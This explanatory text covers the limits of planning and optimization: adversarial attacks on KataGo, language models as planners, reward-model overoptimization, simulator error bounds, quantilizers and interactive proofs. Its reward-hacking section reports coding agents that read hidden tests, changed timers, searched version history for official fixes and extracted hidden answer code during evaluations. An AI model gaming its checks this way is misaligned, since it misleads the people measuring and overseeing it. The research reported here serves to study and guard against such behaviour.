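A second adversary, trained against the protected program, found a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over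 an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

This adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. People can learn its method. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training made it effective again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points,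 with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often the best ring attacks won.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| None | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
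| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One new attack on the program from the nine-round defence won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, but no defence held against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. They suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

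Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo must have weak spots because optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. But these particular losses come from what the network failed to learn, since amateurs can avoid them without playing near-optimally. The losses show that even after millions of practice games, a program can play very well on average and still do very badly in its worst games.

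Against ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than any human. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, starting each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had studied the program for months and won the deciding game with calm territorial play. Some analysts had thought a human would need six stones. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two.

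### Language models as planners

A large language model can write out a plan directly, without explicit search. Several studies up to 2025 concluded that these models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) overturns that conclusion for newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026.

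The evaluation used 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include stacking blocks, running an elevator, coordinating planetary rovers and delivering packages. The block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The problems were written in PDDL, a standard planning language that includes STRIPS. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use tools. A program called VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

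For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and colleagues also ran an obfuscated version of every problem, replacing all the names with random strings. The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, but it removes any help a language model gets from the meaning of words like "truck".

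| Planner | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's small lead depends on the mix of domains. It solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in two domains with repetitive plans, one about making sandwiches and the other about collecting spanners. It solved fewer than Scorpion Maidu in the rovers domain (16 versus 31) and the elevators domain (36 versus 45).

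The model's results on the obfuscated problems are harder to explain by memorization. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it never recognized the other four, and the number of problems it solved in them fell by only 7, the same drop as in the four it recognized.

These models don't guarantee that their plans are valid, so VAL has to check each one. They may also fail to find a plan when one exists, and the plans they do find may not be short. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. The models also need far more computing power. DeepSeek-R1 takes more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips, while the classical planners run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds.

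Some researchers instead have a language model write a heuristic and leave the search to an ordinary algorithm. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) does this with heuristics in Python. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses Rust and greedy best-first search. On problems with numerical quantities, the latter method matched the best specialized planners in many cases. The search applies the actual rules of the problem at every step, so it cannot return an invalid plan, however bad the heuristic is. It also doesn't need to call the language model repeatedly.

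Greedy best-first search gives no bound on the plan's cost. But a heuristic written as a short program can be read and tested, and someone might be able to prove that it never overestimates the remaining cost. A* could then use it to find a lowest-cost plan. Such a proof would be much harder for a network with billions of parameters.

### Does practical success make the hardness results irrelevant?

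Programs now outplay every human at Go and write valid plans of several hundred steps. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, because a hard problem can have any number of easy instances. It also shows that machines can solve some PSPACE-hard problems well in practice, contrary to a common misreading of PSPACE-hardness.

Many real problems have structure that a general method can exploit. SAT is NP-complete, but it is easy if every clause has only two parts. If x is false, the clause "x or y" forces y to be true, which can force the values of other variables in turn. A program can set x to true and follow these consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it tries x as false, and if that also fails, the formula cannot be true. Formulas with longer clauses can have the same structure once some variables are set. Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables, and setting a certain 20 of them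 leaves at most two parts in every remaining clause. A program that is given those 20 variables needs about a million quick checks, one for each way of setting them, instead of checking all 2^1000 ways of setting the full 1,000.

The blocks problems are easy for a similar reason. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but finding a somewhat longer one is not. Corrêa and colleagues observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often just puts every block on the table and builds the towers from there. A slightly more careful version leaves a block alone if it and everything under it are already in their final places. Every other block has to move at least once in any plan, and this method moves it at most twice, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

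How hard a typical instance is depends on where the instances come from. Suppose someone writes random clauses with three different variables each. A random setting of the variables makes any one clause false with probability 1/8, so with n variables and m clauses, the expected number of settings that make the whole formula true is

2^n · (7/8)^m

The expected number of satisfying assignments for a random 3-SAT formula with n variables falls towards zero as n grows if there are more than about 5.2 clauses per variable, so almost no such formula can be satisfied. With very few clauses per variable, almost every formula can be satisfied, and a satisfying assignment is easy to find. In experiments, the hardest formulas have about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half can be satisfied. Cryptographers use problems that seem to be hard for nearly every random instance.

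A designer therefore cannot use a worst-case theorem to predict how well a planner will do on the problems it encounters. But success on test problems is evidence only about problems that arise in the same way. KataGo, a Go program, did very well until it faced an opponent trained to look for its mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that Go players had used the program since 2019 and that, to their knowledge, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

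A planner for the whole world would face intelligent opponents too, and its own actions would create circumstances that its designers had never tested. The formal goal might be hardest to satisfy in those circumstances. The tests would also fall short of the original guarantee, because they don't measure how close a program comes to the optimum. A Go program succeeds if it beats its opponent, and VAL accepts any plan that works. Go also has an exact scoring rule, whereas a planner for the world might have to use a learned estimate.

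### Is learning to act like a human intractable?

A designer could give up on optimal planning and train a machine to act as people do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a stronger hardness claim about this approach. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable. Their abstract concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

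Their theorem imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that does at least slightly better than guessing:

P(A(s) is appropriate) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s contains those appropriate for situation s, and ε is a margin that may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are appropriate, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The engineer only has to do slightly better than that, so she can fail on most attempts and still meet the requirement.

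The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. In this problem, an unknown source supplies pairs of an input and a yes-or-no answer. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to determine which. A fast general learning method could solve this by training on some of the pairs and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program clearly beat a coin flip, the first case would hold. A fast learning method would therefore give fast randomized algorithms for every NP problem, which theorists consider very unlikely.

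In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that the proof works for a method that can learn from every source, but denies that it establishes anything about people. He points out that the informal argument uses D for the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The theorem therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is such a distribution.

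To illustrate the mistake, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the reasoning to declaring a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when that formula might have only two literals per clause, which would make it easy to solve.

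Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that their idealized conditions make the engineer's task easier than the real one, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. Guerzhoy answers that this does not follow, because they have not proved that learning from an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from human data. A report of a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024) states more cautiously that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This allows for a learning method that succeeds because its assumptions suit human behaviour.

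Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof. People can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones whose outputs are practically impossible to learn from examples. If human behaviour includes such cases, that part of it might be intractable to learn. He replies that people have limited working memory and usually write down intermediate steps, which could make learning easier, and that the algorithms they follow may already appear as programs in the training data. Even if part of human behaviour were intractable to learn, that would not be enough to prove the theorem, because the engineer only has to beat guessing by a small margin overall. She can do that by predicting the easy situations and guessing in the rest.

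Language models predict what people write far better than chance, so at least one large part of human behaviour is learnable by this weak standard. Matching people at everything they do is a much stronger requirement, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is feasible. Proving it infeasible would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and then showing that no method with suitable built-in assumptions can learn it.

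## Learned stand-ins for the objective and the world model

A planner compares plans by scoring their outcomes, but nobody can compute those scores if a long simulated deliberation defines the utility function. A designer can instead use a *learned surrogate*, a trained model that replaces the exact search, objective or world model. The usual surrogate for an objective is a *reward model*, a neural network that scores outcomes. Developers of language models show people pairs of answers, record which answer people prefer, and train the network to score the preferred answers higher. If a program can check the results, developers may use an automated grader, such as a set of tests for computer code.

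Any such stand-in, or *proxy*, overrates some outcomes, and a planner that looks for the highest score tends to find them. Suppose the score is the true utility plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If an outcome scores 4 points above average, then in expectation 2 of those points are true utility and 2 are error. This error would be tolerable, because a higher score would still mean a higher expected utility. In experiments, however, the true utility often rises at first and then falls as the score increases.

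### How far a proxy can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" rewards, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model itself towards higher proxy scores.

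They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its original behaviour by the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

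R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce them. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, at about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level when d is 5, at about 2 · 10^11 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy sooner.

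Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment does not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

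Later work confirmed the basic pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that the same rise and fall appears when developers train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Suppose the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no policy can gain more than

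σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws is only about σ√(2 ln N) above average. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on what the data can support from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

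Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be about ln(pM), since moving the policy further risks exploiting errors that the data cannot correct. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, ln M explained 99.0%, and a linear fit in M explained 57.1%, so the test hardly distinguishes the first two. Under either of those, each further improvement takes several times as much data as the last.

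### When the errors take over

How badly a proxy fails depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the common practice of subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the score. The paper calls an error *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential as x grows.

For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². A new policy could raise the probability of an error of at least a million from 10^−12 to 10^−4 and otherwise behave like the original policy. Its average score would rise by at least 100, but its KL divergence from the original would be less than 0.002. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, raising their average by 100 would take a KL divergence of at least 5,000.

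Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the original. If the errors are light-tailed instead, weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit, provided that the utility is unbounded, light-tailed and independent of the error.

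The same distinction matters for an agent that settles for a good enough outcome by picking at random among those that score above a threshold. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the utility, almost every outcome that scores above a very high threshold does so because of its error. The average utility of the agent's choices then falls back to that of a random outcome.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, which suggests the errors were light-tailed too. But they doubt the independence assumption. The fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment also suggests that some assumption fails in practice, because independent normal errors would only have slowed the rise.

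Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do not assume independence. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation r over the situations and actions that a *base policy*, such as ordinary human behaviour, produces. The proxy may be completely wrong about all other situations and actions. They call it *reward hacking* when optimizing such a proxy gives a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

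One of their examples is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, journey times fall as average speed rises. But the policy with the best proxy score has the self-driving cars block the ramps onto the motorway, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps remain stuck.

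### A policy that learned the wrong goal

A policy can also fail even when its reward was correct. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *goal misgeneralization*, where a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Suppose a designer trains a cleaning robot and rewards it, correctly, for emptying bins. In the training buildings, every bin stands beside an exit. The robot could learn to look for either bins or exits and earn the same reward. In a building where the bins are elsewhere, a robot that learned to look for exits will skilfully find its way to one and leave the bins full.

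This robot also gets a low reward in the new building, whereas a robot that hacks its reward gets a high one. A better reward model would therefore not have prevented the mistake. The designer would have needed training buildings where the bins and the exits were in different places.

A policy trained on a formal goal can learn a different goal, even if the goal is evaluated exactly during training, because training covers only some of the situations the policy will meet. A planner that evaluates the utility function each time it chooses an action avoids this problem because it has no separately learned goal. But it has to do that computation while acting, and if it uses a proxy instead, then in every new situation its search will favor actions that the proxy overrates.

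### Reward hacking in current models

Reward models still make mistakes that an optimizer could exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one altered to exploit a known weakness. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. When the alteration removed hedges, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

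Automated graders have their own weaknesses, such as tests that an AI agent can read or a timer that it can change. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks with tools and counted how often they exploited such openings. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that training against scores can teach a model to look for exploits, though it comes from only one pair of models. The survey advises against pooling such rates across studies, because they depend on which exploits each test allows.

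*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four kinds of exploitable flaws in 21 text games, so that a program could detect whether a model had used one. How often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it would cheat in another, even for flaws of the same kind.

Closing the known loopholes doesn't necessarily stop models from trying to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard, unseen programming problems in an environment built to keep the answers from leaking. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. They searched the project's history for the official fix, tried to recover deleted objects from version control, and looked through the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models or the Qwen models.

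*Coding or Cheating?* interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak. If so, the behaviour began as reward hacking and carried over to a setting where it was no longer rewarded, much like the robot's habit of looking for exits.

Newer models do not seem to cheat less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of tasks for AI agents and found that violations generally became more frequent from one model release to the next, up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The tests differed in whether agents could reach the internet or a project's history, so the trend partly reflects differences in the agents' opportunities to cheat.

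Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

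| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its usual method also depends on detecting the cheating, because an undetected attempt counts as a success. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. A designer would have the same difficulty judging whether a machine was pursuing a formal goal competently if the machine could influence its score.

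### Errors in a learned world model

A planner may also have to use a learned simulator in place of the exact world model. A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how much this can distort the value of a policy. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, then for every policy

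|value in the simulator − true value| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how much a single wrong step can change the later rewards, and the other comes from the number of steps at which the simulation can go wrong.

For long horizons this is too pessimistic, because once a simulation has gone completely wrong, further errors cannot make it worse. Since the probability that this has happened by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, the possible losses add up to a smaller bound:

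γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)]

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the lemma by tracking this build-up of errors directly, and proves a bound that cannot be improved even by a constant factor. The table compares the two formulas for ε = 0.001.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total reward | Simulation lemma | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
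| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

Even with the smaller bound, a simulator that is off by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step may give a policy a value that is wrong by half the possible range when γ is 0.999. A planner that picks the policy with the highest simulated value can lose up to twice the bound in value, as when an agent compares estimated values.

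These bounds also require the error to be at most ε for every state and action, but tests usually measure the average error on data collected by an earlier policy. The survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses this average, with an added term for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. A planner searching for something better than past behaviour will usually increase that term.

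Suppose engineers train a traffic simulator on a million recorded lorry journeys, and the simulator has one fault. When a lorry brakes hard in a certain tunnel, it reappears at the far end. The recorded drivers braked hard there only ten times, so the fault barely affects the average error. A planner looking for the fastest route will still send every lorry through the tunnel and have it brake hard. It doesn't need to recognise the fault to do this, because it chooses whichever plan has the highest simulated value. The more plans it searches, the more likely it is to find one that exploits such a fault.

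*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that a better analysis cannot remove the dependence on the horizon, so improvements have to come from how engineers train the simulator. It proposes a minimax objective to reduce the worst error instead of the average one. This should make faults like the one in the tunnel less likely, but only if training uncovers them before the planner does.

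When both the objective and the world model are learned, their errors add up. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a system that simulates H steps for each candidate action and then has a learned evaluator score the result between 0 and 1. If the evaluator's average error is at most ε_eval and the simulator's error per step is at most ε_sim, the estimated value of a candidate is wrong by at most

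ε_eval + min{1, H · ε_sim}

With an evaluator error of 0.05, a simulator error of 0.002 and 50 steps, this comes to 0.15, so picking the candidate with the highest estimated score loses at most 0.30. With 500 steps, the simulator's share alone reaches 1 and the bound is uninformative. The system could instead predict each candidate's final score directly, without simulating the steps. Its loss is then at most twice its largest prediction error, a bound that does not depend explicitly on the number of steps. But training such a predictor requires examples of how similar choices turned out, and no such examples exist for a decision that shapes the whole future.

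### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Most remedies keep the policy near behaviour for which the stand-ins are known to be accurate. A KL penalty is the most common, but its benefit is uncertain. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the original policy. They caution that this may depend on the details of their training. Kwa and colleagues' result means such a penalty also does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Aouad and colleagues mention that combining several reward models or lowering uncertain scores can reduce the problem.

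Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty that comes with a guarantee. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy is r, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Each situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy produces it divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The formula applies only if the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do.

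Suppose an agent makes a single choice, keeping only the best-scoring fraction q of what the base policy might do. Each remaining option becomes 1/q times as likely, so χ² is 1/q − 1. The table shows the guarantee for r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | Lower bound on the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.06 |
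| 1% | 2.67 | −4.1 |

Moderate selection is certain to help here, but keeping only the top 10% might do slight harm. The bound covers the worst case. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, keeping the top 1% would gain about 2.1. To estimate r, the designer would need some measurements of the true reward, which would not exist for a utility function that nobody can evaluate.

When an agent acts over many steps, the penalty has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy includes the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on the probabilities of actions can give a guarantee like theirs in general. The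 table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of their simulations.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward (normally unavailable) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

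The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulations. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results use the best strength of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess which strength to use.

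A *quantilizer* limits optimization directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility when the utility function leaves out something people care about (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. The quantilizer ranks the actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

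No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Therefore, if c(a) is any harm that action a may do, including harm that nobody has thought of,

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected c under the base distribution

At q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base behaviour. If a person would cause a disaster with probability one in a million, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most one in 10,000. No other method that stays within this limit for every possible harm has a higher expected score. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. But at the n = 60,000 that Gao and colleagues reached, the limit is too weak to be much use.

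The guarantee holds however wrong the proxy is, but the same inequality limits the good a quantilizer can do. If only one in 10^12 of a person's possible plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds such a plan with probability at most one in 10^10. Lowering q improves its chances but weakens the protection by the same factor. Achieving a formal goal for the whole world probably requires plans that people would almost never come up with.

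The base behaviour also has to be very safe already. Suppose an ordinary action has a 1% chance of causing some remote disaster and a 1% chance of preventing one. These effects cancel out on average, but the guarantee is based only on the chance of causing harm, so at q = 0.01 it doesn't rule out a 100% chance of disaster.

Acting over many steps weakens the guarantee further. If an agent quantilizes ten actions in a row, each with q = 0.01, the combined factor can reach 100^10, or 10^20. Ranking complete policies and quantilizing once keeps the factor at 100, but there may be far too many policies to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids listing them by adding a penalty term to the reward, and gives an algorithm that finds the resulting policy in time polynomial in the size of a table of states. For a world described by rules, that table could still be exponentially large in the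 length of the rules.

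## Checking a plan instead of finding one

Many problems are easier to check than to solve, so a designer might let an untrusted heuristic or neural network look for a plan, then check the result to get the guarantee that the search doesn't provide. This works well for showing that a plan reaches its goal in the model. It is much harder to show that no better plan exists or that a trained policy never does harm.

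### Valid plans and best plans

To check a STRIPS plan, a program starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, confirming that each action's preconditions hold and then applying its effects. At the end, it checks whether the goal facts are true. The time this takes is proportional to the length of the plan, which can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. Checking the plan for Bäckström and Jonsson's binary counter with 60 facts would take a fast computer decades.

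A short program, such as "use whichever operator is available", can sometimes replace a long plan. But checking that program means predicting where a long chain of simple changes will end, which is the problem that makes planning PSPACE-hard.

A valid plan may also be far from the best one. Showing that a 1,000-step plan is the shortest requires showing that no plan with 999 steps or fewer exists. Few theorists expect every claim of this kind to have a short proof that a program can check quickly, because NP would then equal *coNP*, the class of problems where an algorithm can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer.

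A safety claim such as "no sequence of actions leads to a disaster" likewise means that the planning problem with the disaster as its goal has no solution. A single plan that reaches the disaster would refute the claim, but proving it requires ruling out every possible plan. If actions have uncertain results, even computing the exact value of one fixed policy can be PP-hard.

### A powerful prover and a fast checker

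A checker can do much more if it can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a fast checker that does not trust it, and the checker uses coin flips to choose its questions. By Shamir's theorem (IP = PSPACE), an honest prover can always convince the checker of the right answer to a PSPACE question, and a dishonest prover has only a tiny chance of convincing it of a wrong one. These questions include whether a STRIPS problem has a shorter plan and whether any policy for a POMDP with a short deadline reaches a given value.

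The method turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "not A" becomes 1 − A
- "A and B" becomes A · B
- "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)

The formula (x or y) and (not x or not y), for example, becomes

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy)

"For every y" multiplies the values at y = 0 and y = 1, as "and" does, and "there is an x" combines the values at x = 0 and x = 1, as "or" does. A whole statement then becomes a number, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. P can also be evaluated at numbers like 3 and 5, which have no meaning in logic, and the checker uses these values for spot checks.

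Suppose the prover claims that for every y there is an x that makes the formula true. The prover and the verifier both calculate with remainders after division by a prime, here 101.

1. The prover sends Q(y) = 1 − y + y², which should be the value of "there is an x" for each y. The checker confirms that Q(0) · Q(1) = 1.
2. The checker picks y = 5 at random. Since Q(5) = 21, the prover must now show that "there is an x" really gives 21 at y = 5.
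3. The prover sends R(x) = 5 − 29x + 20x², which should equal P(x, 5). The checker finds R(0) = 5 and R(1) = −4, and combining them gives 1 − (1 − 5)(1 + 4) = 21, as claimed.
4. The checker picks x = 3 at random. R(3) is 98, and the original formula also gives P(3, 5) = (−7)(−14) = 98, so the checker accepts.

Now suppose the prover defends the false statement that some x makes the formula true for every y. The correct polynomial for the "for every y" part is x − x², which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. Unless the checker picks one of these points, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. After two rounds the checker calculates the last value itself, so it accepts the false statement with probability at most 4/101. With a prime near 10^18, this bound is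 about 4 in 10^18.

If a statement has many variables, the multiplications can double the degree at every quantifier, until the polynomials are too long to send. Extra rounds prevent this by replacing x² with x, which doesn't change the value when x is 0 or 1. The number of rounds then grows roughly with the square of the formula's length.

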